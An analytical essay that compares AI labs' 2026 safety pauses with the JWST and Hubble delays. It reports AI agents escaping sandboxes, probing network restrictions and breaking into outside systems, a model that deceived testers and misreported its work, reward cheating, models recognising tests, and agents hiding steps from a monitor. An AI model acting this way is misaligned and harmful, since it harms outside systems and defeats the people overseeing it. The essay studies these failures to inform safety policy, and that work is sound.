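OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records, and on 30 July Anthropic announced that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents. All three happened during cybersecurity tests in an outside company's sandbox, where somebody had mistakenly left internet access open. The models' instructions stated that they had no internet access. Five days later the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported that Anthropic's Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during one of the institute's tests, in which the testers had deliberately given it internet access.

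According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company stopped outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models, briefly stopped its own, and paused its riskier RL training for several weeks. By 31 August it had restarted both kinds of test and most of the training. Some high-risk training tasks stayed on hold pending manual review or better monitoring software.

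Anthropic had relied mostly on the sandbox's settings to contain its models, which made those settings a single-point failure in JWST's terms. During the pause, it added software that blocks an escape attempt, ends the task and alerts a person, and it moved risky tests to stronger sandboxes. It asked outside testers to check each sandbox before use, make sure every task has a solution, state the limits clearly and monitor the models as they work.

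Anthropic also searched the records of its recent internal tests and found several misconfigured sandboxes that models had made use of, though none of these cases had harmed outside systems. *Anthropic has some alignment problems*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that the company reported no successful escapes but did not say whether models had tried and failed. The objection is fair, because a failed attempt is also evidence that something is wrong with the model.

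Anthropic's larger pause came in April, before these incidents. The company was creating reinforcement learning tasks faster than it could check them, and some let models earn rewards by cheating. For about a month it froze all changes to the tasks in its main training runs, rebuilt its review process and required every repaired task to pass a new review. It flagged more than 10 percent of the tasks as faulty. That month it also began a wider security effort, moving roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Each team had to meet strict conditions before returning to its earlier work, and most had done so by early summer.

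The later incidents happened in tests, which Anthropic admits it overlooked in April, especially those that outside companies ran. It had concentrated on training and on its own network. JWST's auditors similarly left out the electronics, and two electronic units failed the following spring. Human reviewers at Anthropic had also dismissed some correctly flagged tasks as false alarms, much as Perkin-Elmer's staff explained away the readings that showed the flaw in Hubble's mirror.

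Unlike NASA, Anthropic could build the faulty version and see how it behaved. It trained a model on 80 real tasks that rewarded cheating or could have. In simulations, the model broke out of its sandbox, attacked other systems and tampered with its own reward. The same model before this training and several of Anthropic's public models did not misbehave as much.

This is useful evidence that the April clean-up prevented something worse, but it doesn't show how much, because a model trained only on flawed tasks is exposed to far more of them than one trained on a mix in which about a tenth are flawed. Anthropic's public models had also passed its checks before release, and in a later assessment Anthropic conceded that those checks had given no warning of misbehaviour as severe as the July incidents. It has since added tests for that behaviour, including one in a faulty environment where the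 task has no legitimate solution.

### OpenAI's September pause

On 20 September an agent in an OpenAI training run got onto the internet. It was supposed to find obscure information in a stored copy of the web. When its searches failed, it probed the network restrictions, reached a public chatbot and asked it for help 18 times, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models*. An automatic stop did not trigger, and staff ended the run by hand two and a half hours after receiving an alert.

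That was five times the August rules' 30-minute limit for the most serious alerts. NDTV Profit does not say how serious this alert was, so the staff may not have broken the rule.

OpenAI stopped the affected run and then paused all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. "Our safety case assumed that the model could not access the live internet," the company said. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. OpenAI's case also assumed that monitoring would catch any attempt that succeeded. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* reports that OpenAI would not resume training the model involved, even though the training had correctly penalised the behaviour.

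KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* links the pause to a different problem. OpenAI had been reviewing its agents' past activity and had disclosed that some had gained access to government websites and other systems. This access and the gap in OpenAI's network controls may both have influenced the decision, but the company's statement mentions only the gap.

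OpenAI decided that before restarting it would confirm that it had closed the gap and attack its own defences again. It told teams of agents to escape from its research systems, and they succeeded. The agents found previously unknown flaws in software that OpenAI used and mistakes in how the company had set up its own services, and some reached the internet. One flaw was in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool, whose maintainers have since released corrected versions.

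OpenAI resumed training on 1 October and announced it on 23 October (The Straits Times, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026). The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* gives the length as 11 days. Eleven days before 1 October is 20 September, when OpenAI stopped the affected run. The wider pause began later, so most of the paused work may have stopped for less than 11 days.

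OpenAI said it found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. There could still be a difficult route, or an easy one that the monitors would notice.

### Whether the same fault came back

The September incident came 23 days after OpenAI restarted its largest run, and its cause was related to July's. Both times, an agent stuck on a hard task looked for help on the internet, which it was not supposed to reach, and the controls that should have stopped it failed. The July agents exploited previously unknown software flaws, while the September agent used an error in OpenAI's own settings.

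The August pause therefore did not fix the broader problem. OpenAI had attacked its own defences that month too, but the September exercise still found serious weaknesses. Some may have been new, because the company had been rebuilding its systems in the meantime, and a rebuild can introduce mistakes, as the repair of JWST's thrusters did.

But the August work probably did limit the damage. In the summer, OpenAI began to stop the tests almost eight weeks after the first unauthorised internet access on 26 May. In September, staff ended the run two and a half hours after an alert, and the worst thing the agent had done was question a chatbot. The two times are not exactly comparable, because the first is counted from the behaviour and the second from the alert. The September agent may also have been less inclined to attack other systems. Even so, monitoring seems the most likely reason for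 such a large difference.

It is too early to know whether the September pause worked better. When OpenAI announced the restart, training had been running again for 22 days, about as long as the gap between the August restart and the next incident. Incidents can also take a long time to surface. By late October the company had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

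### The release that OpenAI shelved

On 28 September, while the pause was still in force, OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra in October as planned. *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* (Moon, 2026) cites a New York Times report that the model had not met the company's safety standards. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in internal tests the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes gave a false account of what it had done, and tended to go beyond its permitted tasks without checking first.

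Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model was less prone to "model laziness", which includes giving up when a task gets hard, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns*. OpenAI had named persistence on seemingly impossible tasks as one cause of the July attack, so the improvement and the failure may have the same source, though OpenAI has not said so.

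The shelved release is the clearest of these episodes in which a test changed a decision. OpenAI held the model back even though it had a launch month and the model was better at finishing its work. But the decision protects only the public. The July and September incidents both happened inside the company with unreleased models, and a test before release doesn't prevent harm a model causes during training.

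### Repairs and new checks

The table separates the work that corrected the companies' own errors from the tests and monitoring they added.

| Pause | Length | Repairs | New tests or monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, April | About a month | Faulty training tasks | New review of every repaired task |
| OpenAI, July to August | Two weeks, or until 28 August for the largest run | Weak sandboxes, risky shared services | Wider monitoring, test based on the attack |
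| Anthropic, August | Several weeks | Wrongly configured sandboxes | Software to detect escapes, rules for outside testers |
| OpenAI, September | At most 11 days | Network settings, shutdown system | Agents attacking its defences |

Some of the entries could go in either column. OpenAI's wider monitoring was new for the tests that went wrong, but the company already used it elsewhere and could have switched it on earlier. The September attacks on OpenAI's defences fully count as added verification, because the agents were looking for unreported faults and found some. This testing was also a condition of restarting.

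The companies' posts do not break down staff time by type of work, so outsiders cannot divide up these weeks as they can parts of JWST's delay using GAO's figures. Some of the time was certainly spent waiting. In August, many Astra tasks sat idle until engineers could move them to more secure systems.

### What outsiders checked

Nearly all of this evidence comes from OpenAI and Anthropic, which have an interest in showing that their pauses worked. The most independent finding comes from the UK AI Security Institute, which caught the misbehaviour in its own tests. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that the institute documented 19 unsanctioned actions, including attempts to create fake online identities. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two of these actions and Mythos 5 took most of the rest. This confirms that the problem was real but provides no evidence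 about the repairs.

METR and Redwood Research, two nonprofits that study AI safety, came closer to checking the repairs. They had already published an independent study of the models' behaviour in the Hugging Face attack. In a separate pilot from 21 July to 11 August, each sent one researcher into OpenAI to examine its monitoring. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the nonprofits found several weaknesses, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions. CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system* adds that they estimated the system could monitor only 75 to 94 percent of the activity of OpenAI's more powerful internal agents. That roughly fits OpenAI's statement that it had been monitoring a "significant majority" of its coding agents.

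The review has two large gaps. It assessed the monitoring as of 21 July, before most of the summer's repairs, and the researchers have not verified OpenAI's claim to have fixed the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards. OpenAI received a 61-page report and could remove sensitive information from the broad public summary. METR and Redwood could not independently disclose what OpenAI removed, though they expect future reviews to be more open. Anthropic also planned to work with METR on an independent review of its own incidents.

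## Whether delay would make an AI project safer

The companies' pauses in 2026 lasted days or weeks, but by September some of their leaders wanted much more time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that another year or two before AI models reach critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. Hubble and Galileo were each delayed by more than three years, and both launched with the faults they already had.

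Extra time improved JWST's hardware when five conditions held. Engineers had a written requirement to measure against, a test that could expose the fault, and the authority to stop work. The design stayed fixed long enough for them to check it, and the project could pay the people who understood it. Hubble and Galileo each lacked at least one of these conditions. An AI project in late 2026 meets some of them better than JWST did and barely meets others.

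### Requirements to measure against

Engineers could tell that the thruster valves were bad and the mirrors were good because specifications limited how much a valve could leak and allowed the mirrors 150 nanometres of error. Without limits like these, nobody can tell whether a repair has worked or when a delay should end.

AI companies are trying to write something similar, called safety cases. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces these to older safety-critical industries. On 29 September, during its training pause, OpenAI published guidelines called *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. They apply to reinforcement learning but not to releasing a finished model or using it within the company, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes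 that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power is hard, because new complexity emerges at each level of ability.

Under the guidelines, developers should have both agents and people search the training tasks for ones that reward cheating, and tune the automatic graders to penalise it. They should store records of what agents did where nobody can alter them, and use models from the training run to attack the sandbox. These procedures are much harder to check than JWST's mirror requirement, which specified a result. Developers should also set thresholds that would block a run, but each company can apparently choose its own.

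Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, thinks the list is good but would not add up to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, he also asks OpenAI to count an attempted escape as an incident even when a safeguard stops it, which would make the requirement apply to the model as well as its safeguards.

By 18 November OpenAI was using safety cases. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review before a model moves from research to employee use, and another before public release. The company now trains its most advanced models without live internet access, and it acknowledges that the new requirements slow its releases.

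At the end of that month its leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities, and wanted developers to demonstrate adequate safeguards before crossing each one. The first limit would depend on whether a developer can reliably monitor its model, according to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). They suggested placing models on the scale using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text, along with other tests.

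Perplexity, the number the proposal would give the industry, has several problems. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, accepts that it is hard to compare between companies and misses gains from step-by-step reasoning, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). OpenAI calculated its published figures with internal code, so outsiders cannot check them. Perplexity also measures ability, not safety, so it could be used to decide when a developer should stop and prove something, but not to judge whether the proof is good.

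### Tests that a model can recognise

Hubble's mirror passed its main test because the test equipment had the same error as the mirror. Galileo's antenna opened in a vacuum chamber test because nobody had shaken it first. Another year of either test would have given the same wrong result.

AI tests can fail in these ways too, and they can also fail because a model can sometimes tell that it is being tested. In 2025 Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deception by AI systems, worked with OpenAI to train models not to act covertly, which includes breaking a rule and hiding it. Their *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* reports that OpenAI's o3 model acted covertly in 13 percent of test cases before the training and 0.4 percent afterwards. But the models' written reasoning often mentioned that they might be in a test. Covert behaviour fell when the researchers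 made models more aware of being tested and rose when they made them less aware. The researchers could not rule out that some of the improvement came from models recognising the test.

OpenAI's 2026 guidelines tell developers to track how often models recognise that they are being tested and to set a threshold that blocks the run. They also say that automatic graders should not see a model's step-by-step reasoning. A model that is penalised for what it writes there could learn to leave out its intentions, and the people monitoring it would lose one of their best sources of evidence.

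A more extreme version of the problem is a model that does badly on tests on purpose. In 2024 Anthropic sketched safety cases for an imaginary model whose developers could not rule out that it was hiding dangerous abilities or undermining their monitoring. For such a model, a low score could mean that it lacks the ability or is hiding it.

Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* reports that in November 2026 Apollo agreed to send a team of six into OpenAI for four months to examine four claims. The claims are that training gave models no incentive to subvert their developers, that strong tests and attacks do not provoke subversion, that models have not attempted it while employees used them, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. The claim about monitors matters most, because if a model could plan something without leaving a trace, a clean record in tests and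 daily use would be much weaker evidence.

Unlike JWST's engineers, AI developers can use a system before they release it and build new tests from what they find. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained for long tasks that failed in ways existing tests had not covered when a limited group used it inside the company. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, and added monitoring that follows a whole task instead of single steps, then restored limited access. JWST's engineers got the same kind of information when a cable snagged during the sunshield's first full unfolding.

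### Twenty hidden faults

A made-up example shows how much the kind of test matters. Suppose a system has 20 hidden faults and the project's tests can find 16. Engineers repair all 16 but introduce, on average, one new fault for every ten repairs. After one round of testing and repair, the system has the four faults that the tests cannot find and 1.6 new ones, or 5.6 in all.

A second round of the same tests achieves much less. If the tests also find four-fifths of the 1.6 new faults, they catch about 1.3, and about 4.4 faults remain after those repairs. If the project then invents a different test that finds half of the remaining faults, repairing them adds 0.2 new faults and leaves a total of about 2.4.

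| Work done | Faults remaining |
|---|---|
| None | 20 |
| One round of tests and repairs | 5.6 |
| Second round of the same tests | 4.4 |
| Endless further rounds of the same tests | 4.3 |
| New kind of test after the second round | 2.4 |

A project with time for only one more round after the first should run the new test, which would leave about 3.1 faults, compared with 4.4 from repeating the old tests. But a new test is harder to plan for than a repeated one, because nobody knows in advance how long it will take to invent.

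An AI model might learn from a repair only to behave well when it recognises a test. If four of the 16 repairs had only this effect, the system would have 9.6 faults after one round instead of 5.6, but the tests would still find only about 1.3. A team that looked only at its test results could not tell these cases apart, and repeating the tests for a year would make it more confident without making the system safer.

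### Cheap repairs for visible faults

AI systems can already do some of the work of fixing faults that tests can detect. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) set agents built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 to work on ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, flattering users by agreeing with their mistakes, and cheating for rewards. For each behaviour, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent proposed a training method, spent about 30 minutes training a small model with it, saw the score and tried again.

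The best methods closed between 26 percent (for flattery) and 96 percent (for reward cheating) of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect one. They also worked on a test the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. For deception, the paper reports 82 percent, while Anthropic's summary gives 85 percent and says that human researchers closed 20 percent.

The comparison with people favoured the agents. The 28 human researchers had up to eight hours each and could not revise their ideas after seeing the results, whereas the agents made dozens of attempts. Chen and colleagues admit this and treat the result as evidence for a division of labour in which people build the tests and agents search for methods. The agents cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a researcher.

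This affects how long a delay needs to be. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, claim that a shortage of human researchers is what limits progress in making AI do what people intend. If so, agents like these could do much more repair work in each month of a pause. But they would speed up work only on faults that can be scored reliably, which in the example are the 16 that tests can find. Chen and colleagues deliberately left out problems whose answers people cannot easily check, such as supervising a system more capable than its supervisors. They also tested only small models, with at most 14 billion parameters, apart from an early trial on an unfinished version of Opus 4.8.

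Chen and colleagues excluded 2.4 percent of the 1,601 runs, or about 38, because the agents had cheated. Some agents resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a luckier score, some built training data that imitated the test, and some hid a forbidden step from the reviewer, which was also Opus 4.8. The 2.4 percent includes only the cheating that the researchers detected.

### Who can stop the work

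A delay doesn't help much if the people who notice a fault can't act on it. At Perkin-Elmer, the people worried about Hubble's mirror could not get their concerns beyond their own division. JWST's 2018 review board wanted workers to feel free to stop a job.

OpenAI's guidelines would have several senior managers review the safety case for each training run, including a research lead or vice president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*. Any of them could veto the run. If nobody acknowledges a serious alert in time, the run should pause automatically. Safety would also count in the performance reviews of the managers in charge of training. This rule may matter more than it seems to, because Northrop Grumman changed its behaviour in response to NASA's grades.

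All of these people work for a company that makes money by releasing models. Mowshowitz would also give vetoes to the board and to ordinary technical staff. His *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* reports that David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned in autumn 2026 and argued that stricter rules would not be enough unless the companies' culture changed. On JWST, an inspector missed the wiring error that ruined the transducers, which supports Robinson's argument.

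Outside evaluators are a partial answer. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo, METR and two organisations that study how models work internally, Transluce and Goodfire. Altman had promised in September to give evaluators the same sort of access as employees, and Mowshowitz argues that the agreements fall short of that. Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how the removals affect its conclusions. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. The agreements cover what evaluators can see and publish, so someone inside the company still has to decide to stop.

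### Holding still and keeping the team

The Arizona team discovered that JWST's detectors were decaying by testing the same detector in 2008 and 2010. AI developers rarely keep a model unchanged for two years. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra about a month after GPT-6 Astra. Micah Carroll, who works on misaligned behaviour at OpenAI, wrote in a comment on the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) that he expected new models every couple of weeks that would significantly raise the consequences of misuse.

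Retraining a model to fix one problem can alter any of its behaviour, whereas replacing a valve on a spacecraft does not affect its mirrors. GPT-6.1 Astra, for example, was more persistent than its predecessor but less honest. OpenAI hoped to reuse the underlying model and repeat the later stage of training. Most tests of the earlier version's behaviour would then be a poor guide to the next version's.

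Delay could be safer for an AI model than for a telescope if the developer freezes the model and examines it. A telescope's detectors decay in storage, and its sunshield film wears each time somebody unfolds it. A stored model does not change, and engineers can attack thousands of copies, damage some on purpose and still release the original. The developer loses most of this advantage if it keeps training the model during the delay.

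Money constrains the leading AI companies less than it constrained NASA in 2008. They worry more about falling behind competitors, and A News reports that OpenAI cited the competitive disadvantage caused by its September pause as a reason for common standards. InfoCom reports that Anthropic also postponed the first stage of training for new advanced models by six weeks, a decision the company says was unrelated to any security incident. A pause might still not lead anyone to work on safety. Nobody was working on Hubble's mirror while the telescope waited, and AI researchers with a release to prepare could easily spend a pause on the next model.

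### Arguments for more time

Amodei's case for delay depends on how developers would use the time. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when people first called for one, because models were too weak to deceive people or carry out attacks, and studying their risks would have been like learning human psychology from bacteria. Current models do misbehave in these ways, so researchers can now study the behavior. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* lists how he would use the time: running the companies more carefully, aligning models with human values, understanding what happens inside them, and testing them for longer.

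Amodei also thinks the time is short. AI now does much of the work of building its successors, which speeds up progress, and he fears that within six to 12 months a group of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over the whole internet. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still calls stopping AI development infeasible and undesirable, and proposes a law that would require outside audits and set speed limits on AI that improves itself.

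It is right to ask first what the time is for, and the history of Hubble supports this. Amodei's figure of a year or two is less convincing, because he does not explain how long any of the work would take. He also writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. Mowshowitz objects in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei gives no reason for believing that it can be, and does not explain how he would find out he was wrong. In 2008, JWST's managers were similarly confident that they would probably launch on time.

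In a July open letter, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies made a more modest request. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing AI down, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet, a distinction Mowshowitz stresses in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Because these tools take time to build, they are worth having even for someone who thinks a delay now would achieve nothing. Danny Sawyer of Google signed although he considers deliberate pacing extremely difficult and possibly more harmful than helpful. He preferred a plan to a panicked reaction in a crisis, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*.

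Altman has suggested that a delay could also give society time to "harden" against new abilities, as CNN's Hadas Gold reported in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026). For example, companies could repair weak software before the public gets a model that can break into it. This would make a delay useful even if the model itself did not improve. JWST's delay had no such benefit, since waiting could not make space any safer for the telescope.

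### Doubts about buying time

The most common objection to delay is that rivals would catch up. *Pacing the Frontier* concedes that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Amodei insists that China must not overtake the United States. According to *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, a post on The Algorithmic Bridge, President Trump rejected a slowdown and China's state-run Global Times called it an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. The post concludes that the slowdown won't happen.

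Mowshowitz replies that the American lead is larger than Amodei acknowledges and that the United States has other ways to restrain China, such as limiting its supply of advanced chips. A company can also use its lead to slow down. After OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, he suggested that Anthropic hold back its next top models until the end of the year unless somebody caught up. But the size of a lead is hard to know. OpenAI's proposed measure can't yet compare two companies in the same country, let alone two countries.

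Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Elon Musk, who endorsed Amodei's essay, doubts that research will slow but thinks companies could hold back new abilities from the public. If he is right, a slowdown would protect only against harm from released models, not against incidents like OpenAI's in July and September.

Another objection is that safety work is most useful on the newest models, and Amodei's remark about bacteria supports it. If the models of 2023 were too weak for researchers to learn much from, the models of 2026 may be too weak for them to learn much about those of 2028. A delay of the same length would then be more useful later. OpenAI's experience with its long-running model also supports the objection, because the failures appeared only when people used it.

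This is a good argument against stopping early or withholding a new model from everyone, but a weaker one against pausing now, because the newest models already show dangerous behaviour that nobody fully understands. Researchers can also study the newest model while the company puts off training the next one.

The remaining worry is that companies would waste the delay. JWST spent much of its 2011 schedule slip waiting for money, and OpenAI's second internet incident came 23 days after the company restarted its largest training run. Amodei acknowledges this risk and writes that the stakes are too high for a delay to be an empty exercise. A company could reduce the risk by publishing, before a delay starts, the new tests it plans to build and the results that would allow it to resume.

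### Where the comparison breaks down

JWST had one launch and no chance of repair. An AI company can release a model to a few users, watch it, and change it or withdraw it, so it doesn't have to find every fault beforehand. That weakens the case for a long delay before each release, at least for faults that cause small, visible harm.

The same reasoning fails for irreversible harm. If a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make it work) or a thief steals them, nobody can recall the copies. A takeover of the internet on the scale Amodei fears would be irreversible too. AI projects also have no launch day that separates safe preparation from dangerous use, because an agent can do damage during training.

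An AI failure can also harm people outside the project. If JWST had failed, NASA and its partners would have lost their own telescope, whereas OpenAI's agents broke into other people's systems when they escaped. Mowshowitz quotes Sean Heelan, who argues that a company should train this way only if it can guarantee not to interfere with others, and that if this is hard to guarantee, that is the company's problem. A builder that bears only part of the harm from a failure will tend to stop testing too soon.

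NASA could delay JWST without falling behind a competitor, because no other agency was about to launch a rival telescope and the distant galaxies would still be observable in 2021. The delay cost NASA money and displaced other missions. For an AI company, delay can also mean losing the lead to a competitor that checks its systems less. In that case, the delay might make the company's own system safer without making the world safer.

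### What a joint international project would change

JWST was an international project, but its partners were building different parts of one machine, not restraining each other. A joint AI project would bring the most advanced training of several countries into one place. Its members would no longer be racing each other, so they could wait without losing ground among themselves. They could also see each other's training runs directly, which would settle many arguments about who is ahead and who is following the rules. A joint project might also avoid a legal problem, since Amodei notes that some useful agreements between competing companies are legally difficult and need government support.

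The plans in late 2026 are much smaller. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic intend to set up a safety standards body by early 2027, according to Mowshowitz, and the United States has arranged a channel with China for reporting incidents. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules* reports that OpenAI has called for international standards that include shared definitions of good evidence. Shared definitions would help with written requirements, the first of the five conditions, without requiring laboratories to merge.

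A joint project would not by itself produce better tests, and it could make hidden faults harder to find. Models would still recognise tests, and one group using one set of tests would miss whatever those tests miss. Separate tests help only if somebody compares the results, which nobody did for Hubble's mirror and its backup. Competing AI companies check each other to some extent by accident, as when OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. A joint project would do better to keep at least two teams with separate tests and require them to compare results.

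An AI project would also need clear authority to stop a run. JWST's review board wanted NASA's launch specialists to take responsibility for the European rocket, but the specialists refused because they did not control it. Several governments sharing one AI project could easily end up in the same position, each able to raise concerns but none able to halt the work. Public funding adds another risk, because a project that depends on yearly budgets can end up waiting for money rather than test results.

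How much time the project could take would depend on who joined. If a country or company able to build equally capable systems stayed out, its progress would set the deadline for the members. Amodei makes coordination with authoritarian governments the last of his three steps and warns that it would be hard to check whether they comply.
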